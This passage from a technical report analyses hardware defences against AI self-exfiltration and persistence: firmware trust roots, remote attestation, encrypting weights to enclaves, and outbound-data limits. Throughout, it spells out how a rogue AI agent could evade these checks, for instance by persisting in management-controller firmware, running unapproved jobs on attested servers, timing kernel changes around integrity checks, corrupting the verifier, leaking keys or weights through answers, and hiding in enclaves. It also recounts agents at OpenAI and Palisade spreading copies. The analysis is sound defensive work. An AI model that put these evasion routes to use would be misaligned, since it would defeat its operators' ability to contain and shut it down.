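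Checking the hash also cannot detect an intruder who has taken over the firmware while it is running. A controller with the AMI flaw would have passed the check, because its firmware was exactly what the manufacturer had released. Trust roots deal with altered firmware such as iLOBleed. When the flaw is in genuine firmware, they mainly force an intruder to break in again after the controller restarts, and the operator still has to install the fix.

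### How much the gap matters

A server can start its main processor correctly and still hold altered code in one of its other chips. The management controller would be the most useful of these chips to an AI system trying to persist, because it can undo the clean-up. Operators who re-imaged a server through an altered controller could not be sure that the reinstallation had really taken place. No public case so far involves an AI agent altering any component's firmware.

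Like the main board's firmware chip, a management controller has far too little storage for a large model's weights, so an implant there could hold little more than a stolen password or a small program that reconnects to a model running somewhere else. An implant in a disk's firmware has much more room because it can hide data on the disk itself, as the Equation group's did, but weights stored there do nothing until another program loads them into accelerators. If the operators have shut down every running copy of the model, an implant that tries to reconnect has nothing to connect to unless it can download the weights again, which is possible if the model is open but should not be if the developer keeps the weights private.

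The variety of components gives less protection than one might infer from Kaspersky's estimates for disks. Those estimates date from 2015 and are based on human labour, and the Equation group still covered most of the large disk makers. Management controllers are also less varied than disks. Competing server makers often buy their controller software from AMI or build it on OpenBMC, so a single flaw can affect several brands.

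Separating the networks is probably the better defence. If controllers are on a separate network, an agent that has taken over an ordinary server cannot simply log in to its neighbours' controllers. But Kerner explains that in many servers the main system and the controller share one physical port, and that a controller that loses its settings may join whatever network the port is connected to. Network rules also don't cover the internal connection between each controller and the server it manages. TechSpot reports that an attacker who controls the operating system may be able to modify the controller through this connection. Moore advises operators to block it and to keep controllers from reaching one another.

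A developer should also be able to cut the power without using the management controller. Many data centres can do this remotely through the power equipment in each rack, but that equipment has firmware too, and runZero (2026) lists Raritan power devices among the affected products. As a last resort, someone can disconnect the server by hand, which is slow for thousands of machines but works whatever firmware they contain.

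## Measured boot and remote attestation

Secure boot checks software locally and produces no evidence that another computer can verify. A company with ten thousand servers also needs to know remotely which of them started the software it approved. Measured boot records what started, and attestation lets a machine send that record elsewhere in a form that malicious software on the machine cannot rewrite. Both usually rely on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores keys and boot measurements and signs reports of those measurements.

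### A record that later code cannot undo

A TPM contains a set of registers, each large enough for one hash. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the registers used during start-up. It can only extend them, which means that the TPM combines the old value with a new hash and stores the result:

new register value = H(old value joined to the hash of the next component)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Only a restart returns these registers to their starting value.

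In this example, a machine starts a loader, then a kernel, then a service manager, the program that launches everything else. Each stage hashes the next one and extends the register with that hash before letting it run. The hashes below are made up and four characters long.

| Component measured | Register with the approved kernel | Register with an altered kernel |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0000 | 0000 |
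| Loader, hash 7a1c | H(0000 7a1c) = b842 | H(0000 7a1c) = b842 |
| Kernel, hash e05b (52e8 if altered) | H(b842 e05b) = 16f9 | H(b842 52e8) = 9d30 |
| Service manager, hash 39d4 | H(16f9 39d4) = c3a7 | H(9d30 39d4) = 04be |

The service manager is identical in both cases, but the final values differ because each one depends on everything measured before it. The altered kernel cannot avoid being recorded, since the loader measured it before it ran. Once running, it can extend the register with false hashes, but to hide itself it would need an input that turns 9d30 into 16f9. A program could soon find one here, because four hexadecimal characters allow only 65,536 values, but the search would be infeasible with SHA-256.

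Real machines record more than three components. The test system in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) records nine measurements in five registers, covering the programs themselves, the Secure Boot settings, the kernel's start-up options and two security policies.

The final value shows that something changed but not what, so the machine also keeps a log of every measurement. Anyone with the log can repeat the calculation and check whether the result matches. Keylime's *Attestation Security*, the documentation for an open-source attestation system, explains that any program can add entries to the end of the log, but if an earlier entry is changed, the log no longer matches the register.

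The TPM does not inspect software, so its record is reliable only if the first component measures accurately. Altered firmware could start a malicious loader and send the TPM the hash of the approved one, and every later value would look correct. Thomas and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker cannot change the firmware. An operator who cannot assume that needs a separate chip, such as Google's Titan, to measure the firmware before it runs.

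### How a machine proves what it started

An attestation typically goes as follows.

1. The verifier, a service on another machine, sends the server a fresh random number.
2. The server's TPM signs that number together with its register values, using a private key that other software cannot read.
3. The server returns the signed report and its log.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, and confirms that the key's certificate leads back to a TPM manufacturer it accepts. It then recalculates the register values from the log and compares the entries with a list of expected values.
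5. If everything matches, the operator's systems admit the server. Otherwise they refuse it.

As with SPDM, the random number prevents an old report from being reused. The manufacturer's certificate shows that the TPM is genuine, but Keylime points out that it does not identify the machine containing the TPM. Operators therefore have to record which TPM belongs to which server, or the verifier could apply the wrong list. On a rented virtual machine, the TPM is often a program run by the cloud provider, and the customer usually has to rely on the provider's assurance that it works properly.

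Attestation also makes it much easier to withdraw an old loader with a known flaw. A company that runs its own verifier can remove the loader's hash from its list of accepted hashes. A machine using that loader will still start, but it will fail the next check. The Keylime project recommends checking the loader's hash this way instead of relying on Secure Boot.

Engineers usually describe these arrangements using terms from RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), which defines seven roles.

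| Role in RFC 9334 | Example in a data centre |
|---|---|
| Attester | The server that reports on itself |
| Verifier | The service that checks the report |
| Relying party | The job scheduler that acts on the result |
| Endorser | The manufacturer that vouches for the TPM |
| Reference value provider | The software maker that supplies the expected hashes |
| Verifier owner | The staff who set the verifier's rules |
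| Relying party owner | The staff who decide what a pass entitles a machine to do |

In the passport model, as Birkholz and colleagues call it, the server gets a result from the verifier and shows it to other services. In the background-check model, the other service receives the server's report and forwards it to the verifier. A passport works even when the verifier is briefly unavailable, but it can remain valid after the server's state has changed, so operators should make it expire quickly.

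### Credentials only after a pass

Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* gives an unusually full account of attestation in a large company's data centres, as of May 2024. A Google server can have several trust roots, such as one that measures what the main processor starts and another for a network card. Whenever a server's intended hardware or software changes, Google's management system writes a new policy for that server, signs it and stores it on the server. For each trust root, the policy lists its identity, the firmware version it should run and the measurements it should report.

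Before assigning work, the job scheduler sends random numbers to the server's trust roots and compares their signed responses with the policy. If the server passes, it receives short-lived credentials for its task, which the task needs for most interactions with other services on Google's network. If the server fails, it gets no customer work, and an automated repair system tries to re-image it.

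Google also ties each server's identity to its start-up record. The server stores, in encrypted form, the private key that identifies it to other machines. According to Google, the Titan chip will decrypt the key only if the approved firmware and kernel have started. The ability to use the key is therefore evidence of a correct start, and a server that starts anything else cannot identify itself to other machines, even if nobody is actively checking it.

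An intruder who installed a bootkit on such a server would control a machine that could not communicate with the rest of the data centre. Google describes the design but gives no figures for how often it has stopped an intruder, so the case for it rests on the mechanism alone.

### What a pass proves

Passing remote attestation is strong evidence of which code started and on which hardware, provided that the trust root and the first measurement are sound. It does not show that the code is free of flaws, since a kernel with an undiscovered bug still has the expected hash.

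A start-up record does not show what has entered memory since. In *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, a draft published by the research organisation MITRE, Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) warn that a machine can pass its start-up check and later load unauthorised code, acquire a rootkit (malicious code that hides inside the kernel) or begin sending data out. If a server is checked only at start-up and runs for three months without a restart, its latest result could be three months old.

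Attestation does not check what a program is used for, and this is the most useful gap for an AI system trying to persist. An agent could use a stolen account to submit a job, which the scheduler places on a server with an approved kernel and inference program. The job then loads a model and starts sending it instructions. The server still passes attestation because every hash is correct. The groups of containers that agents started at OpenAI could likewise have run on servers with perfect start-up records.

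Spina and colleagues propose extending the verifier's checks beyond start-up to the hashes of container images and of the files that configure an AI system's safety filters. They treat weights as data and would check them during decryption, because hashing more than 100 gigabytes at every start would take too long. These checks could catch an altered model or a replaced container image. An unapproved job that used the approved model would still pass, unless the operator also had a rule about who may start the model and why.

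Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* similarly notes that protected hardware does not restrict what a manipulated model does through the interfaces it is allowed to use. It recommends a program outside the model that permits only listed actions and releases credentials only for those. Attestation can help confirm that this program is running unaltered, but the program's rules are what restrict the model.

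### Measuring a machine while it runs

Operators can narrow the gap after start-up by continuing to measure. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which *PDRIMA* (2025) traces to 2004, does this. When a program starts or opens a file that the policy covers, IMA hashes the file, adds the hash to a log and extends a TPM register. A verifier that collects the log regularly can detect a program that is not on its list of approved programs. In *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), researchers ran an unlisted script on a server, and Keylime could detect such violations in under a second. It could then revoke the server's network and disk encryption keys, effectively isolating it.

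IMA would have a good chance of noticing the new programs that Palisade's agents installed to run their copies. It is much weaker against code in Python and similar languages, because a program can fetch or generate such code as it runs, as Spina and colleagues note. According to *PRA-TLS* (2026), Ruffin and colleagues also found five vulnerabilities that let attackers avoid detection by IMA.

IMA is part of the kernel, so an intruder who controls the kernel can switch it off or falsify its results. Thomas and colleagues therefore also used LKIM, which repeatedly examines the running kernel for the changes an intruder would need to make to stay in control. When they loaded a malicious kernel module as a test, the next LKIM measurement detected it.

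They tested the cost on a four-core desktop computer that filtered email messages between two networks.

| Task | No attestation | Attestation every 60 seconds | Attestation every 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages handled in 10 minutes | 84,060 | 83,328 | 82,956 |
| Seconds to compile a Linux kernel | 775.5 | 777.7 | 793.6 |
| Web requests served per second | 9,846 | 9,828 | 9,652 |

Even at the shortest interval, message handling fell by only 1.3% and compiling took 2.3% longer. Thomas and colleagues report a 0.7% loss for the web server, but their figures for the 15-second interval work out at 2.0%. An attestation took 5.48 seconds on average, of which LKIM used 5.05. Thomas and colleagues emulated the TPM in software, so a physical chip might take somewhat longer, and the percentages may not apply to a server with eight accelerators.

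The overhead is small enough that it should not deter an AI developer. Coverage is a bigger problem, because both tools examine files or the kernel, while a rogue model runs mostly in the accelerators' memory. Spina and colleagues say that evidence about how programs use GPU memory depends on what each manufacturer makes available, and that there is no standard for it yet.

At the recommended default interval of 60 seconds between checks, an intruder with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could send out about 7.5 gigabytes before the next check, which is less than 1% of a one-terabyte model. Sending a password would take a fraction of a second. Checks this frequent could therefore interrupt a large transfer of weights, if some part of the intrusion shows up in the measurements, but they would come too late to prevent the theft of credentials.

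An intruder could also try to restore the kernel just before each check. Thomas and colleagues reduce the opportunity for this by measuring the kernel first and the programs that depend on it immediately afterwards. They assume no attacker can corrupt the kernel quickly enough, and at the right moment, to fit between those measurements, because such an attack takes skill. They also exclude attackers who tailor their code to deceive LKIM. Both assumptions are reasonable for most human intruders but less safe for an AI agent that can study the measuring software and automate its response. Checking at unpredictable times would help. Running LKIM in a separate virtual machine, as Thomas and colleagues recommend, would also help.

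### Deciding which machines may return

Attestation is most valuable after a break-in. Operators can revoke every machine's credentials and issue new ones only to machines that restart and pass a check that they started the approved software. This also shuts out any server the investigators overlooked until it passes. Operators who clean up one server at a time, as OpenAI's responders partly did in July 2026, have to know which servers the intruder reached, and any they miss remain on the network.

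Google uses this approach for security flaws, whether or not anyone has exploited them. If researchers find a flaw in version A of the kernel, Google releases version B and gives every server new credentials that Titan will decrypt only after version B has started. It also revokes the old credentials, so a server still running version A is cut off from its cluster until it updates. The same procedure works for a flaw in the start-up firmware, because Titan measures that too.

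Google can also recover from flaws in Titan's own firmware. The chip's hardware lets each firmware version obtain only the keys for its own version number and lower ones. If version 5 turns out to be unsafe, Google installs version 6 and encrypts the new credentials with a version 6 key. An intruder who controlled version 5 could not decrypt them, because the hardware enforces the limit.

A server that an AI agent has taken over should get new credentials only after its operators have repaired the firmware, re-imaged the disks and restarted it, and the verifier has checked the new start-up record. Spina and colleagues require a verifier to treat every restart as a new session and carry over no trust from the previous one.

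Re-imaging a server reliably removes an intruder only if the firmware beneath the operating system is intact. If altered firmware makes the first measurement, the server could pass attestation while the intruder still controls it. Operators therefore need a separate chip to measure the main firmware, as well as reports from the server's other components. Google's policies are designed for this and list every trust root in a server.

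Operators must also replace every secret the server held. Thomas and colleagues observe that even a brief corruption can have a permanent effect if it discloses a secret.

An AI agent that controls a server might also block restarts to avoid a clean start. Birkholz and colleagues describe a timer in protected hardware that forces a restart unless it keeps receiving fresh evidence that the machine is healthy. The timer is meant to counter malware that keeps control of a device by blocking updates, but it would also prevent an agent from keeping a server running indefinitely. This works only if the verifier can detect that something is wrong, because a server that keeps passing its checks will keep resetting the timer.

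### Stale lists, false alarms and the verifier

The list of expected values is difficult to maintain because each new kernel, firmware fix or change of settings produces a different hash. Good machines fail if the new value is added late, and machines with known flaws pass if an old value stays on the list too long. Google avoids much of this by generating the policy from the same records it uses to plan updates and repairs, so a server with a replacement network card also gets a new policy.

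Smaller operators depend more on their suppliers to publish the right hashes. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for these hashes, which NVIDIA already uses for some products. A common format helps with firmware and kernels but does little for research code, which changes too often for published lists of hashes to stay current.

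Google says that most of its attestation failures come from bugs in software updates, not from attacks. *PRA-TLS* reports that Ruffin and colleagues also saw false alarms in experiments with Keylime when the operating system updated unexpectedly. Even a false alarm rate of one in a million reports would produce 144 false alarms a day across 100,000 servers that each report once a minute.

Staff who see that many false alarms will be tempted to ignore them or loosen the rules, and they may mistake a real intrusion for another bad update. Google's system automatically stops an update when failures rise, and it re-images failed servers without finding the cause first. Re-imaging immediately is sensible for recovery, but it can destroy the evidence of an attack unless the operator first saves a copy of the disk.

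A simple pass or fail also discards useful information. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026), a study of communication between vehicles and roadside equipment, points out that such a result does not show whether someone has tampered with a machine or its evidence is merely old. Spina and colleagues add a middle result, an alert, for unusual behaviour that does not yet justify cutting a machine off, but they treat any firmware mismatch as a failure. These rules may still change, since MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* was a draft open for comment until the end of August 2026.

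The verifier is an attractive target, because whoever controls it decides which machines the company trusts. RFC 9334 assumes by default that nobody has compromised it. An AI agent in control of the verifier could admit machines that should fail. It could also make good machines fail, and Keylime warns that this could set off failures throughout a network. If the operators' own computers had to pass the same check, the agent might lock them out while they were trying to respond.

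An agent could achieve much the same by changing the list of expected values or stealing the key that signs it. At OpenAI, a verifier that kept its keys with the cluster's other stored secrets would have been at risk. The verifier and its signing keys should therefore be on separate machines that no AI agent can log in to, and changes to the list should require approval from at least two people. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that the verifier can first attest to the system that relies on it. This detects altered software on the verifier, but not a malicious entry that someone used a valid account to add to the list.

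Spina and colleagues also worry about an intruder who suppresses bad results on their way from the verifier. They would record results in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards, and they would treat a machine as untrusted if it sent no report for two intervals, or two minutes at the default setting. The time limit stops an intruder from hiding a compromised server by disconnecting it from the verifier, but a fault in the reporting network could shut down thousands of healthy servers at once. Google's schedulers keep the public keys and the list of revoked policies on their own machines, so they depend less on central services. A revoked policy therefore remains valid on each scheduler until the updated list arrives, although Google can send one out quickly in an emergency.

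## Encrypting model weights to approved hardware

Google gives a server its credentials only after the server has proved which software it started. An AI developer can similarly store a model's weights encrypted and release the key only to an approved program on approved hardware. An AI agent that copied the encrypted file to a rented server would then be unable to decrypt the weights and run the model there. This defence targets self-exfiltration more directly than any other defence built on trust roots.

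### Where the weights have to be readable

Companies have encrypted stored files and network traffic for decades, and guessing a 256-bit key is as hopeless as finding a second file that matches a SHA-256 hash. Model weights are harder to protect while the model is running, because accelerators need them unencrypted. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes them as too immature for models of this size.

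The weights have to be readable somewhere, which can be inside an enclave, a region of a processor whose contents the hardware shields from both the rest of the machine and the machine's owner. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the processor encrypts an enclave's data before writing it to memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. An administrator who reads that memory sees only encrypted data. The hardware also disables debugging tools inside the enclave and can sign an attestation report about the code running there. Engineers call this approach confidential computing. Some enclaves hold a single program and others hold a whole virtual machine.

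The protection has to extend to the accelerators too. In one arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the accelerator has its own enclave and receives the key directly, so the main processor only passes along encrypted data. In another, an enclave on the main processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator. The first arrangement can fail in fewer ways, because the weights are never readable on the main processor.

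### One request from start to finish

Suppose a hospital uses a model on a rented cloud server to summarise a patient's notes. The developer wants to keep the weights secret, the hospital wants to keep the notes secret, and the cloud provider wants to assure both that it can read neither. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer encrypts the weights in advance and puts them in ordinary cloud storage. A key service, which stores keys and uses them only under set rules, controls access to the key that decrypts them.

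1. The cloud server starts an enclave containing the inference program and copies the encrypted weights into it.
2. The enclave generates a new public and private key. It sends the key service an attestation report that includes the public key.
3. The key service checks the report against its list of approved programs. If the program is on the list, the service encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
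4. The enclave recovers the key, decrypts the weights and loads the model.
5. The hospital's software checks the enclave's attestation report as well, then encrypts the notes so that only the enclave can read them.
6. The enclave decrypts the notes, runs the model and returns an encrypted summary.

Steps 1 to 4 happen when the service starts, and the last two repeat for each request. All messages pass through ordinary programs on the cloud server, which can deliver or drop them but cannot read them. Anyone who intercepted the reply in step 3 would need the enclave's private key to read it, and that key never leaves the enclave. An altered inference program would have a different hash, so the key service would refuse its request.

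The inference program contains no secrets, so the developer, the hospital and the cloud provider can all inspect its source code. They also need to know that the running program came from that source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a reproducible build, in which everyone who compiles the same source gets identical bytes and can compare the results.

### Who controls the key

With this design, defenders have to guard a 32-byte key and the service that releases it, instead of a terabyte of weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put that service.

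| Location of the key service | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | Convenient, and may already support enclaves | Someone with the developer's cloud administrator account can change the release rules |
| A separate machine that the developer owns | A stolen cloud account cannot change the rules | The developer has to build a secure service that checks attestation reports correctly |
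| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves protected hardware | Difficult to build, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage |

The first option looks weak against an AI agent on the developer's own network. An agent that gained administrator rights, as those at OpenAI repeatedly did, might be able to edit the release rules without breaking into an enclave. Requiring two people to approve every rule change would help, as long as the agent could not act through both accounts.

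Old inference programs can cause the same trouble as old boot loaders, so the developer has to promptly remove any flawed version from the key service's list.

The key service could also help operators find unauthorised copies, since every copy that starts from the encrypted file has to request the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging these requests and, for particularly risky models, keeping the key service offline except when someone needs it. A complete log should shorten a search like OpenAI's in July 2026, provided nobody has kept an unencrypted copy. Operators could then refuse to release the key again, which would prevent copies from restarting but not stop those already running.

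### Five levels of security

The best-known scale for the security of model weights comes from the US research organisation RAND (2024). RAND interviewed about 30 experts and defined five security levels, each by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, with keys in a key management system |
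| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Restricted access, through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Enclaves, and hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use |

An AI agent working inside a company is hard to place on this scale because it has an insider's access, which RAND considers from SL3 onwards, but may have the technical skill of a much stronger attacker.

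In 2024 RAND thought that nobody could yet achieve SL5, its highest security level, and that enclaves on GPUs were not ready for production. But the experts it consulted overwhelmingly agreed that enclaves were the right next step. They disagreed about almost everything else at the highest security levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

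The newer work on SL5 is much more concrete. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft, published in March for a task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its defences are designed for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. The proposed network has no connection to the outside world. Systems that can read the weights sit in a more isolated section of the network, which is confined to one building and runs only tested and signed code.

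Thiergart and colleagues class models that try to exfiltrate themselves as a form of insider threat. Their draft has no measures specifically for that threat, because they expect the defences against states to cover much of it. One of their general rules already helps by keeping research experiments run by AI models outside the section that holds the weights, so an agent that broke out of its experiment would still have another boundary to cross.

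Current accelerators do not meet the draft's requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on an enclave in the main processor, so a flaw in that processor can also expose the accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues advise companies to approach chip makers early because new security features take years to develop.

By August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argued that a company could build an SL5 facility with proven technology, if the facility only runs finished models. Securing such a facility is a narrower goal than protecting a whole AI company. The design relies on strict separation between systems, one-way data links, and mathematical proofs for critical components. Because the facility's software is fixed and its connections are limited, RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and trial projects.

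### What laboratories say they have deployed

Anthropic introduced a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). The measures it has made public include limits on outgoing bandwidth, control over which software staff computers can run, and approval by two people for sensitive actions. They are meant to stop non-state attackers, which puts their goal closer to SL3 than to SL4. Anthropic has since begun publishing regular risk reports that cover its security controls.

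The paper on confidential inference came out a month after the ASL-3 announcement. It describes a reference design, not Anthropic's servers, so it is not evidence that Claude runs this way.

The Canadian developer Cohere sells a service based on enclaves. Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud provider can see what customers send to the model, and it plans to publish the serving software so that auditors can check this (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). The service is meant to protect customers' data, which doesn't require keeping the weights secret. Still, it suggests that running models in enclaves has become commercially practical since RAND's 2024 assessment.

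Developers who want to place secret weights on a customer's own servers need a shared way to state who may decrypt them. The security company OPAQUE has proposed an open format for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* gives the example of a business that runs an agent over its internal records, with a model whose weights only an approved serving program may use. The release conditions accompany the model, and a change in the program's measurement changes the decision to release the weights. However, Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips, so it tests the rules but not the hardware that must enforce them.

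### An agent inside the boundary

Under this design, an intruder who copies the stored file can't decrypt it if the key service works correctly. An intruder who takes over the inference program could still get the weights, because that program has to read them to run the model. A bug in how the program handles incoming data could let an intruder run code inside the enclave. The attestation report would still look correct, and the enclave would hide the intruder from security software elsewhere on the machine.

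Running inside an enclave does not by itself let a model read its own weights, because its commands usually run on an execution server, which can be entirely outside the enclave. An agent would have to break into the inference program from that server or get a harmful change into an approved version of the program. The second route is a particular concern at companies where AI agents write much of the code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic regard the computers that build the enclave program as an especially attractive target, because malicious code added there would be in a program with a valid hash.

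Unauthorised jobs are also a problem for weight encryption. Ordinary attestation does not catch them, so the approved inference program receives the key no matter who started it. A key service can narrow this gap by releasing keys only for jobs that a person has approved.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave training and research out of their design, but they warn that an unprotected backup of the weights would defeat the design's protection. They suggest that a developer either train the model inside an enclave or destroy the unencrypted weights once an encrypted version exists. Thiergart and colleagues add that even with a strict list of approved operations, someone might extract data by combining operations that are each harmless. Current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this.

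### Three physical attacks

In autumn 2025, researchers published three ways to defeat enclaves by attaching a device to a server's memory. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) credits one, WireTap, to Georgia Tech and Purdue, and another, Battering RAM, to KU Leuven and Birmingham, and puts the cost of the equipment between $50 and $1,000. Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* lists the Intel and AMD technologies that these two attacks defeated. The third, TEE.fail, extended WireTap to newer memory.

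| Attack | Access needed | Result | Intel's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Physical access to a server with DDR4 memory | Defeated Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Specific to third-generation Xeon processors, and out of scope |
| WireTap | Physical access to a server with DDR4 memory | Defeated Intel SGX | The same |
| TEE.fail | Physical access to a server with DDR5 memory, and control of its operating system | Defeated Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, and allowed forged attestation reports | Physical attacks of this type remain out of scope |

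Intel's replies are in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025). According to a press account quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes and also undermines NVIDIA's confidential computing. Schneier objects that enclaves are supposed to withstand physical access. Intel can fairly say that it never promised this, but customers who rent an enclave because they don't trust the machine's owner get much less protection than they may expect. RAND's online guide repeats one vendor's claim that enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access, which these attacks contradict.

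Attacks that need physical access are less of a concern with an AI agent than with a spy. An intelligence agency can bribe a technician or place an employee in a data centre, but an AI working over a network would have to pay or deceive somebody to get the device attached. Guards, locked racks and rules about who may open a server therefore protect against AIs as well as spies.

The forged reports are more worrying because they can affect more than the server that somebody opened. According to CyberInsider, the attackers could extract a key and use it to produce valid Intel reports without a real enclave. A key service that accepted any genuine Intel chip might then send the key that decrypts the weights to an ordinary program on a distant machine. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping a list of the processors in its own data centres, accepting reports only from those, and removing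 any processor that leaves the building.

### Limits on outgoing data

Encryption protects the stored file, but somebody who takes over the inference program can read the weights and try to send them out. Encryption is usually paired with a limit on how fast data can leave the building. The limit works because models are large and most legitimate results are small. The table gives the transfer time for a model with a trillion weights of one byte each.

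| Limit on outgoing data | All the weights | A quarter of the weights, shortened to four bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 28 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 12 days |
| 5% of the full model's size per year | 20 years | 2.5 years |

The right-hand column reflects RAND's warnings that models often work reasonably well with only four bits per weight, and that part of a model may be enough to provide dangerous abilities. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the full file. The 5% limit is RAND's example for SL4 and applies to all of a protected site's connections combined. A separate limit on each server would achieve little if an intruder controlled thousands of them.

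RAND's examples for SL3 show how individual allowances can add up. One sets a total limit of 1% of the weights per year. Another gives each approved researcher one gigabyte a month and suggests a maximum of 50 accounts. At that maximum, the accounts could send out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte model. That may be acceptable if 50 separate people hold the accounts, but an AI agent might control many of them at once.

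Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit physically, so that it holds even if every monitoring program fails. Larger transfers would move on encrypted disks. The limit would also affect legitimate work, and they acknowledge that it could make training across several sites impractical. To save bandwidth, they suggest processing results inside the boundary and sending out only what people need, for example by removing the model's reasoning from its answers.

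Anthropic says its systems can block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. In its ASL-3 announcement, it expected to lower its bandwidth limits over time, until even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. It also found that setting limits forced staff to learn where data was leaving the company, which made them better at detecting intrusions.

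The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The effect may depend largely on the system. A research cluster can often manage with a low limit because its results are small, but a popular chatbot has to send out huge amounts of text.

No realistic limit on outbound data will stop small secrets from getting out. Even at 5% of a terabyte per year, or about 13 kilobits per second, sending a 32-byte key takes about a fiftieth of a second. The encrypted file should therefore sit behind the same limit as the readable weights. Otherwise, an agent could copy the file freely and would need only the key to use it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that thieves might keep an encrypted copy for years, hoping to obtain the key or break the encryption later.

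### Weights hidden in answers

A public chatbot has to send text to its users, so an intruder on its inference server might hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) tested a defence in which a separate, trusted server recomputes a sample of the answers and compares them with what was sent. On one 30-billion-parameter model, this reduced the hidden data that could escape to less than 0.5% of the traffic. They estimate that if a service sends out roughly a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

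The false alarm rate is less clear. Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another. At a million answers a day, the first rate would mean fewer than 10,000 false alarms and the second would mean 100.

In a follow-up study, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found a more serious problem when they turned the 2025 method into an alarm that sounds at the first dangerous result. On four models, the alarm missed one kind of leak completely and went off for almost every normal series of 250 answers. The original method did not specify how to combine results over time, so the failure reflects this way of applying it more than the underlying idea.

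The paper's own test adds up weak evidence from many answers and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, as long as normal traffic resembles the traffic used to set it up. It caught the leak that the older alarm had missed in every trial, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model. It was less effective against intruders who knew the random numbers used to generate each answer. On one model, a leak of 0.03 bits per token went undetected for 250 answers.

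At that rate, an intruder who controlled every server of a service sending out a terabyte of text a day would take about three years to leak a one-terabyte model, assuming about four bytes per token. Leaking a 256-bit key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or a few long answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also conclude that very slow leaks remain a danger for small secrets.

This method detects tampering with the inference program but, as Rinberg and colleagues note, not a model that reveals its weights as part of its normal behaviour, because the trusted server would produce the same text. That would be a concern only if the model could read its weights, which is another reason to keep the weight files away from servers where agents run commands.

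### When the enclave protects the agent

The hardware that protects a hospital's notes from a cloud provider could also hide an AI agent from the machine's owner. A provider that suspected a customer of running an escaped model could not read the enclave's memory to check, nor could it see the agent's instructions, stored passwords or messages.

This kind of secrecy already has legitimate uses. With Cohere's service, the provider cannot see what a customer asks the model to do. In the customer deployments that the Agentic AI Foundation describes, a business runs an agent on a model whose weights it cannot inspect. People set up and pay for both arrangements, and can end them. But both hide some of what operators would want to see if a model began to misbehave, so a developer that uses enclaves needs to decide in advance which records of an agent's actions will leave the enclaves.

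An enclave prevents others from reading its contents, but it can still be switched off. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that administrators can normally shut down or reconfigure a cloud service through its control system, even when they cannot see inside the service. Cutting the power ends the program and erases whatever it held only in memory. The agent could keep an encrypted copy on a disk, but to restart it would need to get the key from another system, which investigators could also try to find and shut down.

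The host can also refuse to run enclaves, or offer them only to customers whose identity it has checked. It can usually learn which program an enclave started with, because the program normally isn't secret even when its data is. A host could therefore require customers to use inference software it has approved, though it might not know which model they had loaded. It can also see how much computing power, electricity and bandwidth the enclave uses, and who pays the bill.

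Finally, the weakness that the 2025 attacks exposed would help an owner who suspects that an agent is hiding in an enclave on their server, because the owner has the physical access those attacks require.

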